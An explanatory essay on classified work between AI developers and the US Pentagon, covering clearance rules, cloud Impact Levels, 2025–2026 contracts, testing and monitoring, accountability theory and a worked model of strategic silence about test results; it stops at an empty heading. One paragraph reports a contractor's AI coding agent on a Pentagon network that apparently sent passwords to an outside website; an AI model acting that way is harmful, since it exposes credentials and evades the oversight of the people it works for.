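# Classified Collaboration Between AI Developers and Defence Agencies, and Public Accountability

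## Who tests military AI, and what classification changes

Companies that build large AI models now supply them to defence agencies, help those agencies test them, and forecast the dangers that current or future models may pose. Governments keep much of this work secret. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War under the Trump administration). The best-known suppliers are OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and, until early 2026, Anthropic.

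Military AI developers and defence agencies have reason to keep a model's failures secret, because a full account of them would help an adversary cause them. But this secrecy also denies voters, and often their representatives, the facts they would need to judge whether the models work and how soldiers use them.

A closed evaluation is a test or risk analysis whose methods or results are withheld from the public. Some closed evaluations involve no state secrets, because a company may withhold a result for commercial reasons. Classification is narrower and has legal force.

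### Classified information and who may see it

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to approved people because its disclosure could harm national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets three levels based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

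A security clearance is the government's approval, granted after a background check, for a person to see classified information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may still see only what their task requires, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a translation tool is not entitled to see the results of a targeting trial.

The Pentagon itself says that officials often misclassify information. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* quotes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which Feinberg, the deputy secretary, complains that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications". According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials have original classification authority, error rates are high, and overclassification is frequent. A secret stamp on a test report is therefore imperfect evidence that publishing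 the report would do harm. Feinberg's remedy is a pilot of AI tools that help classify and declassify documents.

### What changes when a model moves onto a classified network

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency, defines the levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that still needs protection, with stricter rules at Level 5. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

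The public guide has no Level 7 and refers customers who need a service above Secret to the intelligence agencies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) calls Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. The guide does not include the rules that bind an AI developer working on those systems.

At Level 6 the provider must run the service on dedicated equipment, separate from what it runs for other customers. Users reach the service through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret data, which is its only connection according to *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide from Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud security. The software may change little, since DISA expects the classified service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. Staffing changes more, because the people who operate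 a Level 6 service must be US citizens who have passed a background investigation and hold a clearance, according to the same guide.

Classification disrupts the way an AI developer usually improves its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving certain kinds of help. On its commercial service, staff can study conversations that a filter has flagged, see what the model refuses to do and adjust the safeguards. On a closed network, those records cannot leave. A safety researcher who is a foreign citizen or has no clearance cannot read them, and a cleared colleague who has seen a classified failure cannot describe it to that researcher. If a cloud company runs the model on the developer's behalf, even the developer's cleared staff may see nothing unless the contract gives them a role.

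An AI service needs two approvals to run on these networks. DISA first assesses whether the service is secure enough to hold Pentagon data and grants a provisional authorisation. The official responsible for a particular military system then accepts the remaining risk to that system's information and grants an authority to operate. Both approvals concern data security. A model can receive both and still misread a satellite image, so a report that the Pentagon has "cleared" a company's AI for Level 6 is not evidence that the model is accurate in war.

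### The agreements from 2018 to 2026

The public argument over such work goes back to Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to find objects in drone footage using machine learning. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and in June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. Maven continued without Google, and by early 2026 a later version from the software company Palantir was running Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks.

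On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon did not commit to spending that amount. The companies were to produce "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little human input. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) made more information public in September 2026, using records The Intercept had sued to obtain about the same four companies.

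Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the terms for later deals in an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July, and to use models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), this means a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI.

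What that policy permits depends on what the law forbids. In a letter to Hegseth of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The requirement that commanders keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force comes from a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Financial Express reports that Hegseth answered such worries at a Senate hearing by comparing a supplier with conditions to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". The comparison is persuasive about who should choose targets. It is less persuasive about reliability, because the maker may know the product's limits better than the buyer does, and aircraft makers do set limits on speed and load.

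*Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused in February to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the administration told federal agencies to stop using its technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court over the designation. Rivals quickly reached their own agreements. Warren's letter dates xAI's deal for classified systems to 23 February and an OpenAI agreement to 28 February. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely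 on a single model, whoever the supplier.

The widest set of agreements came on 1 May 2026. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and Google develop leading models, while Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computing that models run on. Warren noted in July that Reflection, a start-up, had yet to release any model publicly. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense on 1 May that some of the eight were still settling details. The announcements gave no prices or delivery dates.

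Later additions have been for unclassified work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and gained versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) places these versions at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified work. Anthropic's 27 October deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, has the same limit. ExecutiveGov's October summary of the Pentagon's AI deals lists no new classified-network agreement after May. However, such a summary can include only what officials announce, and Breaking Defense mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

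### Testing a model, testing a system and monitoring its use

Officials and companies use "testing" to refer to quite different kinds of evaluation. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. A targeting aid that passed its trials may be used for another purpose months later, without anyone testing it for that purpose.

Tests for dangerous knowledge examine a general-purpose model, often before any customer has it. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to defeat them. Developers do most of this testing themselves, partly by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm. Government bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI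 Security Institute also test models by agreement with the developers. Government specialists matter most in tests on nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are classified.

Tests for a military task measure how well a whole system (the model, its data, its software and its operators) does a stated job under realistic conditions. The Pentagon is responsible for these tests. The office that buys a system arranges trials during development, the armed services have their own organisations for trials with troops, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the trials of major programmes and reports to Congress.

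The January memo puts this testing under pressure. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to remove, created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a test. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only after months of security testing, and that was for unclassified work. But security testing checks whether data is protected, and there is little public information about accuracy. Warren asked in July how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use. When Michael compared them for reporters in September, he described user preference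 and speed rather than error rates, saying that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either.

Monitoring begins once people use the system, and should catch mistakes that trials missed, unapproved uses and changes in behaviour after an update. The developer does much of this on a commercial service, but on a classified network the Pentagon holds the records and the developer sees only what its contract and its staff's clearances allow. The Pentagon's published figures for GenAI.mil count 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, but don't measure how often the answers were wrong.

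An incident that WIRED reported in October 2026 suggests what monitoring can miss even on an unclassified network. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), a contractor connected a personal AI coding agent to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network, where it ran for about two months and appears to have sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. If the report is right, no prior test of the model would have prevented the incident, because the fault was in where someone connected it.

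### What public accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability is public when the forum is the public or a body that acts for it.

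The definition is stricter than everyday use. For Bovens, transparency is not enough, because publishing a document does not ensure that any particular forum examines it. He also excludes accounts that the actor is free to give or withhold. By this test, the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May informed the public, but accountability would have begun when someone entitled to an answer asked about the contracts. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, though these can be as informal as a ruined reputation.

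Several forums could hold classified AI programmes to account. The public can vote and protest, but it has no clearance and relies on what others disclose. The legislature controls the money and can hear secret evidence in committee. Courts can order a remedy once someone with the right to sue brings a case. Auditors can examine records and recommend changes, but they usually cannot enforce them. Boards of cleared experts can follow the technical detail, but they may have no right to publish what they find. Cleared oversight is scrutiny by people who work outside a programme but hold the clearances to read its records.

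In Bovens's account, one forum can find a fault and another can act on it, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then presses the minister. Classification can break that link, since an auditor who has read a secret test report may be unable to describe it to the people with the power to respond. Warren's letter shows a difficulty at an earlier stage, when a legislator can ask questions but, without the contracts, has little basis for a judgement. She wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the May contracts beyond the lawful-use standard, despite earlier requests, and she asked for the full text and for answers in unclassified form where practicable.

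## Arguments for and against closed evaluation

Senator Warren's letter asked the Pentagon for contracts and accuracy comparisons. Officials could reply that releasing some of this would help an enemy, and they might be partly right. But an evaluation consists of test questions or missions, data, the model's answers, the tricks that made it fail and a final score, and a good reason to withhold one of these may not apply to another.

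Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the relevant arguments about other state secrets, such as covert operations and surveillance, and some apply to AI testing better than others.

### Reasons for keeping an evaluation closed

Publishing the results of a dangerous-capability test can help people misuse the model. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through a difficult step in making a nerve agent, a report containing the full exchange would give readers the instructions, and even a bare statement of the finding would tell them which model to try. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article about state secrets in general, treats keeping information from people who would misuse it as the classic justification for secrecy. He adds that intelligence analysts build "mosaics" from fragments that look harmless. For example, a delayed release and the name of the testing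 laboratory might together reveal what the testers found.

However, malicious users of a model on general sale can find a dangerous capability even if it is kept secret, while other developers and the companies that sell chemicals don't know to prepare for it. Pozen imagines US health officials who discover a new virus and say nothing for a while to avoid a panic. They may be right about the panic, but people who would have taken precautions lose the chance, and the officials' expertise in disease gives them no special skill in weighing one harm against the other. Secrecy is easiest to defend for a fixed period while the developer repairs the safeguards, and much harder once so many people use the model that somebody will probably find the capability anyway.

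Adversaries can also exploit published weaknesses. If an image classifier misses tanks under a certain kind of netting, an opposing army could learn from a public report which netting to use. This argument is stronger for military systems than for most software, because opponents actively look for flaws and repairs may take months. Publishing a summary figure is safer than publishing the flaw itself, but it still carries some risk, since an opponent who knows that the error rate is high in fog could choose to attack in fog.

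The main difficulty is that secrecy may hide the weakness from allied forces, civilian customers and outside researchers who might have fixed it, but not from an opponent. A classified service may closely copy the commercial one, so an opponent may be able to study a nearly identical model at leisure. Pozen collects evidence that heavy secrecy has damaged security in the past by keeping agencies from sharing information. He cites Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who concluded in his history of the Cold War that the secrecy system prevented the US government from assessing its enemy accurately.

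Some tests are realistic only if they use secret material. A trial of a targeting aid needs real sensor images and plans, and a test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons needs the classified answers. Publishing the questions would also spoil them, because a developer could train its next model on them, and that model would then score well from memory.

This is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but evaluators could still publish the scores. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, gives a precedent from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government surveillance. Congress required officials to review the court's significant opinions for declassification, and the redacted versions showed the public how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Patel infers that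 the government could release more about national security AI than people commonly assume. The comparison is limited, because a redacted opinion can still contain the court's reasoning, while a score of "94% accurate" means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the test was. Someone who has seen the questions would have to vouch for them, which makes the record of overseers with security clearance important.

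The last argument for secrecy is that people report faults more candidly in private. Leiden University's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) gives the example of the British government, which refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq and claimed that Cabinet could not work effectively without confidentiality. An engineer who finds that a model invents map coordinates might likewise say so plainly in an internal report but soften the finding in one that journalists, competitors and lawyers will read.

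Pozen accepts that privacy can help officials change their minds and take advice, but argues that it need cover only what people said. The public knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, and this knowledge doesn't seem to stop them from reasoning together. By the same logic, the Pentagon could keep a tester's notes private and still announce that the test took place and publish its conclusions.

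The candour argument is also less convincing for a company's testers than for the Pentagon's own. A developer competing for a contract has a reason to play down faults to the Pentagon, its customer, and classifying the conversation doesn't remove that reason.

### What is lost when the public cannot see

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar explains how secrecy weakens each of the usual ways citizens control a government. Voters cannot reward or punish performance they know nothing about. People cannot form independent opinions if officials control the facts. Sagar cites Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who studied half a century of American polling and found that administrations had used their control of information about foreign affairs to lead public opinion.

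Public debate also suffers, because officials can appeal to what Sagar calls suppressed evidence. When the US attorney general Alberto Gonzales defended warrantless surveillance, he said it had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he could not give examples because the programme was highly classified. An official could similarly claim that an AI targeting aid had reduced civilian deaths in secret trials. Citizens would be unable to check the claim, but could not simply dismiss it either, because they have accepted that the government must keep some information secret.

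Sagar doubts that more transparency is a sufficient remedy. Somebody has to decide how much harm a disclosure would do, and nobody can do that in public without revealing the information. The decision is therefore left to the executive, whose own conduct is in question, which Sagar compares to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

Defenders of secrecy can reply that citizens have consented to it. Pozen thinks this reply has some force if the public has expressly authorised officials to keep certain secrets and someone later reviews how they used that authority. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, goes further, arguing that a democratic state's right to rule includes a right to classify, whereas most defences treat secrecy as an exception that necessity forces on a democracy. On her view, this right doesn't depend on what a particular secret contains, just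 as the way a legislature passed a statute can give people a duty to obey it even if they think it is mistaken.

But Mokrosinska also denies that governments have a right to privacy. A private matter is nobody else's business, whereas a government must answer to its citizens, so they can still demand oversight of what it keeps secret. Even this strong defence of classification therefore leaves room for accountability in Bovens's sense. The defence also applies to states rather than companies, so a developer that hides a poor test result to protect its sales cannot claim an elected government's authority for doing so.

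Closed evaluation can also reduce public trust. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that secrecy in democracies is based on mistrust between the governing and the governed and makes that mistrust worse. If he is right, concealing even good test results may make people less likely to believe the Pentagon when it does announce good results.

### Hidden errors and groupthink

Secrecy can also make the work worse. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that fewer people help to shape a secret policy and that officials can more easily conceal its failures afterwards. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Deeks thinks that Congress would probably not have given President Johnson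 such broad authority to use force in Vietnam if more legislators and officials had known the truth.

A closed group can also make mistakes without lying to anyone. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Deeks expects AI to increase this danger because so few national security officials can judge an AI system. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed officials at several levels who admitted that they didn't understand basic AI concepts. If the few people who understand a targeting model also recommended buying it, nobody in the group has much reason to ask whether it works.

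Pozen argues that the group who know a secret can be small as long as it is diverse. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If they told several Justice Department lawyers, the plot might collapse, because those lawyers' main job is to enforce the law. A classified AI trial could similarly include a statistician from an office with no stake in the purchase. This could be done without publicity, but a rule would have to require the group to admit such a person, because its members have little incentive to do so themselves.

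The overall damage done by secrecy is hard to estimate. Pozen points out that a researcher would need to measure both the secrecy and the quality of many decisions, and could study only the secrets that had become public. The evidence consists mostly of well-known failures and plausible psychological explanations. Openly run programmes also fail, and nobody has a representative sample of the secret programmes that succeeded.

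### When the seller is also the assessor

A developer that evaluates a product it sells has a conflict of interest because it profits from a good result. Without lying, it can choose tests on which its model does well, stop testing after a favourable result or describe a failure as outside the intended use.

Deeks gives some evidence that sellers of military AI exaggerate. She refers to reports that contractors on programmes such as Project Maven persuaded the Pentagon to buy unremarkable technology by describing it in military language. Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request government records and sue for them, but it doesn't apply to contractors, and the public usually doesn't know what is in their contracts.

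In risk forecasting, a developer predicts dangers from current or future models for a defence customer. The developer may be tempted to play down a danger in its own model, or to exaggerate a danger that would lead the Pentagon to buy more of its services. Forecasts are also harder to check than test results because the predicted danger may be years away. The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf has criticised the Pentagon's contracts for this kind of work.

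The developer knows how it trained the model and has the staff to investigate odd behaviour, so an evaluation without its help could miss a lot. A company that hides a fault risks losing its next contract, particularly now that the Pentagon uses several suppliers, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. These checks should work fairly well for a translation tool whose users notice mistakes within days. They work less well for a system meant for a rare crisis, because a fault could stay hidden for years, and the officials who chose the supplier would also prefer favourable results.

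### A worked example of chosen silence

Classification makes the conflict of interest worse. If secrecy rules sometimes forbid developers to publish test results, the public cannot tell whether a developer that withholds a result is obeying the rules or hiding a poor score.

The calculation is an illustration adapted from a disclosure model that Ronald Dye published in 1985. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, presents the original version, in which a company may or may not have news for its investors and the investors cannot tell which. Here the developer always has a result but may not be free to publish it. The numbers are invented, and the assumptions are as follows:

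- The quality of the model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer knows it exactly.
- Rules forbid publication with probability p, whatever the quality.
- When the rules allow publication, the developer either publishes the true result or stays silent. It cannot publish a false one.
- The audience knows p but cannot tell forced silence from chosen silence. It judges a silent developer by the average quality of all silent developers.
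- The developer wants the audience's estimate of quality to be as high as possible, and publishing costs nothing.

If p is 0, everything is published. Smith explains why with an example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. An employer will assume that the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. The remaining students now average 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 a reason to reveal their grades. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain.

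Forced silence stops the unravelling because some silent developers have good models. Let t be the model quality at which a developer that is free to publish its results is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. It publishes results for any model better than t and withholds them for any model worse. At t, outsiders must form the same estimate of the model's quality whether or not the developer publishes, so t must equal the average quality of all silent developers' models.

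That average comes from two groups. Forced silence accounts for a share p of all results, with an average quality of 1/2. Chosen silence accounts for a share (1 − p)t, because the developer is free to publish with probability 1 − p and its quality is below t with probability t. The average quality in this group is t/2. Putting the groups together gives:

t = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)t × t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t]

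Multiply both sides by the denominator, and then by 2:

2pt + 2(1 − p)t² = p + (1 − p)t²

Subtract (1 − p)t² from both sides and collect the terms that contain p:

t² = p(1 − 2t + t²) = p(1 − t)²

Both t and 1 − t are positive, so taking square roots gives t = √p(1 − t), and therefore:

t = √p/(1 + √p)

With p = 0.25, √p is 0.5 and t is 1/3, so the developer hides the worst third of the results it was free to publish. These make up 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 of all results, the same share as those it was forced to withhold, so half of the withheld results are withheld by choice. As a check, the results withheld by force have an average quality of 1/2 and those withheld by choice have an average of 1/6, so the overall average is 1/3, which equals t.

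By the same algebra, the total share of results that are unpublished is √p, and the fraction of those unpublished results withheld by choice is 1 − √p.

| Chance that rules forbid publication (p) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Results left unpublished | Share of silence that is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | – |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.64 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

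The most surprising row is p = 0.01, where a rule that blocks only one result in a hundred leads to ten in a hundred being withheld. This happens because developers can withhold poor results and let others assume the rule blocked them. Under stricter rules, a larger share of the withheld results were actually blocked, but the public sees fewer results.

Suppose a trusted party certifies every case in which the rules forced a developer to stay silent. The audience then estimates the quality of a certified developer's model at the average of 1/2, up from 1/3. A developer that stays silent without a certificate must have chosen to, so the unravelling starts again and developers publish everything they are allowed to. With p = 0.25, the share of unpublished results falls from a half to a quarter. The public knows why the results in that quarter are missing, but still learns nothing about the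 quality of any particular model among them.

Certification has to be nearly complete to work this well. Suppose the certifier confirms only a random 90% of forced silences. Once those cases are removed, the rules forbid about 3.2% of the remaining results (0.025 out of 0.775). The formula then gives t ≈ 0.15, so the developer still hides roughly the worst 15% of what it could publish. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of company sales, where the threshold for disclosure falls as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information.

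Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Officials may be more likely to classify a serious failure than a success, in which case a certificate would suggest failure and could alert an adversary. A developer might also ask a friendly official to classify a poor result, which would make its silence compulsory and qualify it for a certificate. If publishing has a cost, developers will withhold some results even if certification is perfect. Smith's version with costs implies that a cost of 0.05 on the quality scale would keep the worst tenth of publishable results hidden.

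Real companies also publish more bad news than such models predict, according to a study of company forecasts by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith mentions. Smith suggests that managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for honesty. A developer with those concerns would hide less than the formula implies. The threat of a lawsuit may be weaker on a classified network, though, because a potential plaintiff might never learn of the fault.

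### Letting citizens choose the kinds of secret

A certifier could show that a decision to withhold information followed the rules, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be. The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes that citizens do this openly. He observes that some policies citizens would approve of work only in secret. Officials can't ask citizens to approve a particular secret without revealing it, a problem that, as Pozen recounts, Thompson named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. But they can ask citizens to approve a general kind of secret.

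Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned this into a test, which Sagar quotes. Under it, the government may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is withholding details. Citizens should be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details after officials carry it out. For example, a government would need public approval to have secret prisons, but it could keep any particular prison secret.

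Congress could debate in public whether the Pentagon may withhold information from AI tests, including the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, the error rates of targeting systems and the names of suppliers whose models failed. Legislators could decide this without seeing the prompts. For example, they might let the prompts stay secret until the developer had fixed the problem but refuse to let the Pentagon withhold the suppliers' names.

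Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not be made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test could allow secret actions because it applies only to the maxim. But an official applying the test could easily imagine that the public would approve. The philosopher David Luban argues that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will be made public. Thompson's open debate would do this for the general rules.

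Sagar objects that giving reasons for a secret can also do harm. Intelligence agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a programme exists, and a public debate about it would defeat the purpose of refusing. If the executive decides when an explanation is too dangerous, it can avoid explaining or offer only generalities. Sagar's example is the US intelligence budget, where officials refused for decades to reveal even the total. The former CIA director William Colby told Congress that publishing even one figure would lead to a debate about why it had changed, and soon to disclosure of the details. This example has become weaker since Sagar's article, because a law passed in 2007 made the government publish the total every year, and most of the details are still classified.

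Thompson concedes that some policies would fail if the public knew even their general outline. Few AI evaluation policies seem likely to be of this kind, since the public already knows that the Pentagon tests AI and that testers look for ways around safeguards. Sagar's worry about generalities is more relevant, because the May agreements allow "lawful operational use", and citizens cannot judge a policy in advance if that phrase is all they know about it.

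### Shallow and deep secrets

Thompson's test requires people to know that a secret exists. Pozen builds his theory around this condition, using a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding information but don't know what it is, and deep if they don't know that there is anything to find out. If the Pentagon announces a trial and classifies the result, the result is a shallow secret. A trial that nobody outside a small office knows about is a deep one.

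Most state secrets fall in between, and Pozen judges their depth by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they find out. A failed trial known to twenty engineers on the same project is a deeper secret than one known to ten engineers, five auditors and five congressional staff, because the auditors and staff have different duties and can challenge the engineers.

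The depth of a secret matters because most ways of forcing disclosure depend on someone asking. A FOIA request has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows enough to bring it, so neither is much use against a deep secret. Pozen also thinks deep secrets may be more likely to leak, because an unhappy insider has fewer people to complain to. His example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who exposed a secret surveillance programme by telephoning the *New York Times*.

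Deep secrecy, which hides even the existence of a secret, adds little to most of the benefits of secrecy. Testers can speak candidly in a meeting that everyone knows took place, and the Pentagon can admit that it tested a model on a secret mission without revealing the mission. But if an agency has found a way to sabotage a rival's AI system, just announcing a test of the technique could alert the rival. Pozen accepts that deep secrecy may be useful in cases like this, but he is sceptical of letting a small group decide alone when such cases arise.

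His main remedy is to require officials to disclose the kinds of activity they carry out, their reasons and their legal authority, while keeping the particulars secret or giving them only to Congress. He also suggests a register of documents like Sweden's. A register of AI evaluations could list the date, supplier and type of test without the result. In the worked example, the audience would learn from such an entry that a result existed, and from a certified reason for withholding it whether the silence was forced.

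Pozen himself points out one limit of the distinction, which is that almost any secret looks shallow if someone describes it generally enough. The public knows that the Pentagon tests AI on classified networks, but this doesn't help anyone ask about a particular model that failed a particular trial. Jenny-Brooke Condon, another law professor, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. People may know for years that a programme exists and still be unable to find out whether it breaks the law.

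### The double black box

Deeks uses "double black box" to describe opaque AI inside secret national security programmes. The first box is the classified programme, which outsiders cannot see into, and the second is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users and programmers generally cannot follow. In the Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that this combination will make it harder for overseers to check the executive, and that the officials making the decisions won't fully understand them either.

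She argues that government lawyers may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, and so whether anyone obtained it unlawfully. She also argues that influence over operations will move from lawyers and policymakers to the engineers who decide what a system should prioritise. After a mistaken strike, investigators may not know which agency was responsible, and even if they find out, they may not be able to tell whether the fault lay with the developer, the data or the operator.

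Evaluation matters more for an AI system than for a human adviser. A legislator can ask a general to explain a recommendation, but an AI system may not reliably explain its own. Records of how often the system was right under known conditions are then some of the best evidence available, and a closed evaluation keeps those records secret.

Deeks's remedies mostly extend procedures that already exist. She wants Congress to pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law for covert action, and to require reports like those it receives on offensive cyber operations. She also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff, a review process across executive agencies and a board of experts. In a lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks said that people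 can agree on procedures more easily than on what AI should be allowed to do. She expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless there was a major crisis.

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's programme on liberty and national security, agrees with much of Deeks's diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. Her most important criticism concerns the reports to Congress. Deeks models these on laws that deal with separate events, such as a covert operation or a troop deployment. An AI system that helps commanders may run all day and influence thousands of small decisions, so Congress would first have to define which decisions or incidents it wanted reported. It would also have to decide whether it needed the training data, the outputs or a simulation, and Patel asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate any of these.

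Patel is also doubtful about voluntary openness. Deeks wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI and perhaps how it tests its data, and cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a precedent. Patel replies that such explanations could be boilerplate. The directive, for example, calls for "appropriate" human judgement without specifying what is appropriate or who decides. She wants Congress to require more specific disclosures, including declassification reviews or public summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to compile. She also wants to strengthen the agencies' internal overseers, although she notes that the administration was cutting their staff and budgets when she wrote in July 2025.

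Deeks and Patel disagree most clearly about technology companies. Deeks includes them among the outsiders who can sometimes see what the government keeps secret and have some leverage over it, though she acknowledges that they might misrepresent their products. Patel thinks they are unlikely to restrain agencies, since they promote military AI as a national necessity and warn that regulation would hold back innovation. Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions showed that a company can resist, but the Pentagon found other suppliers that accepted its terms.

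## What the released Pentagon contracts show

The terms those suppliers accepted stayed mostly secret until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had requested them under FOIA and then sued, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has put the files online. According to Biddle, the government heavily redacted many of the documents.

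The released documents cover the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and later amendments. Only one contract among them, OpenAI's, concerns deployment on classified networks. When Biddle wrote, the government had not yet produced the equivalent contracts with the other companies.

Before this release, the public had announcements and procurement records. OpenAI announced its agreement in June 2025 as a way to transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations", with examples such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice also mentioned warfighting. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, reproduces that notice and shows that the Pentagon extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Poulson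 reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of the possible $200 million by the spring of 2026. The procurement record showed that the agreement had changed, but not what OpenAI now had to do.

### What the four companies agreed to do

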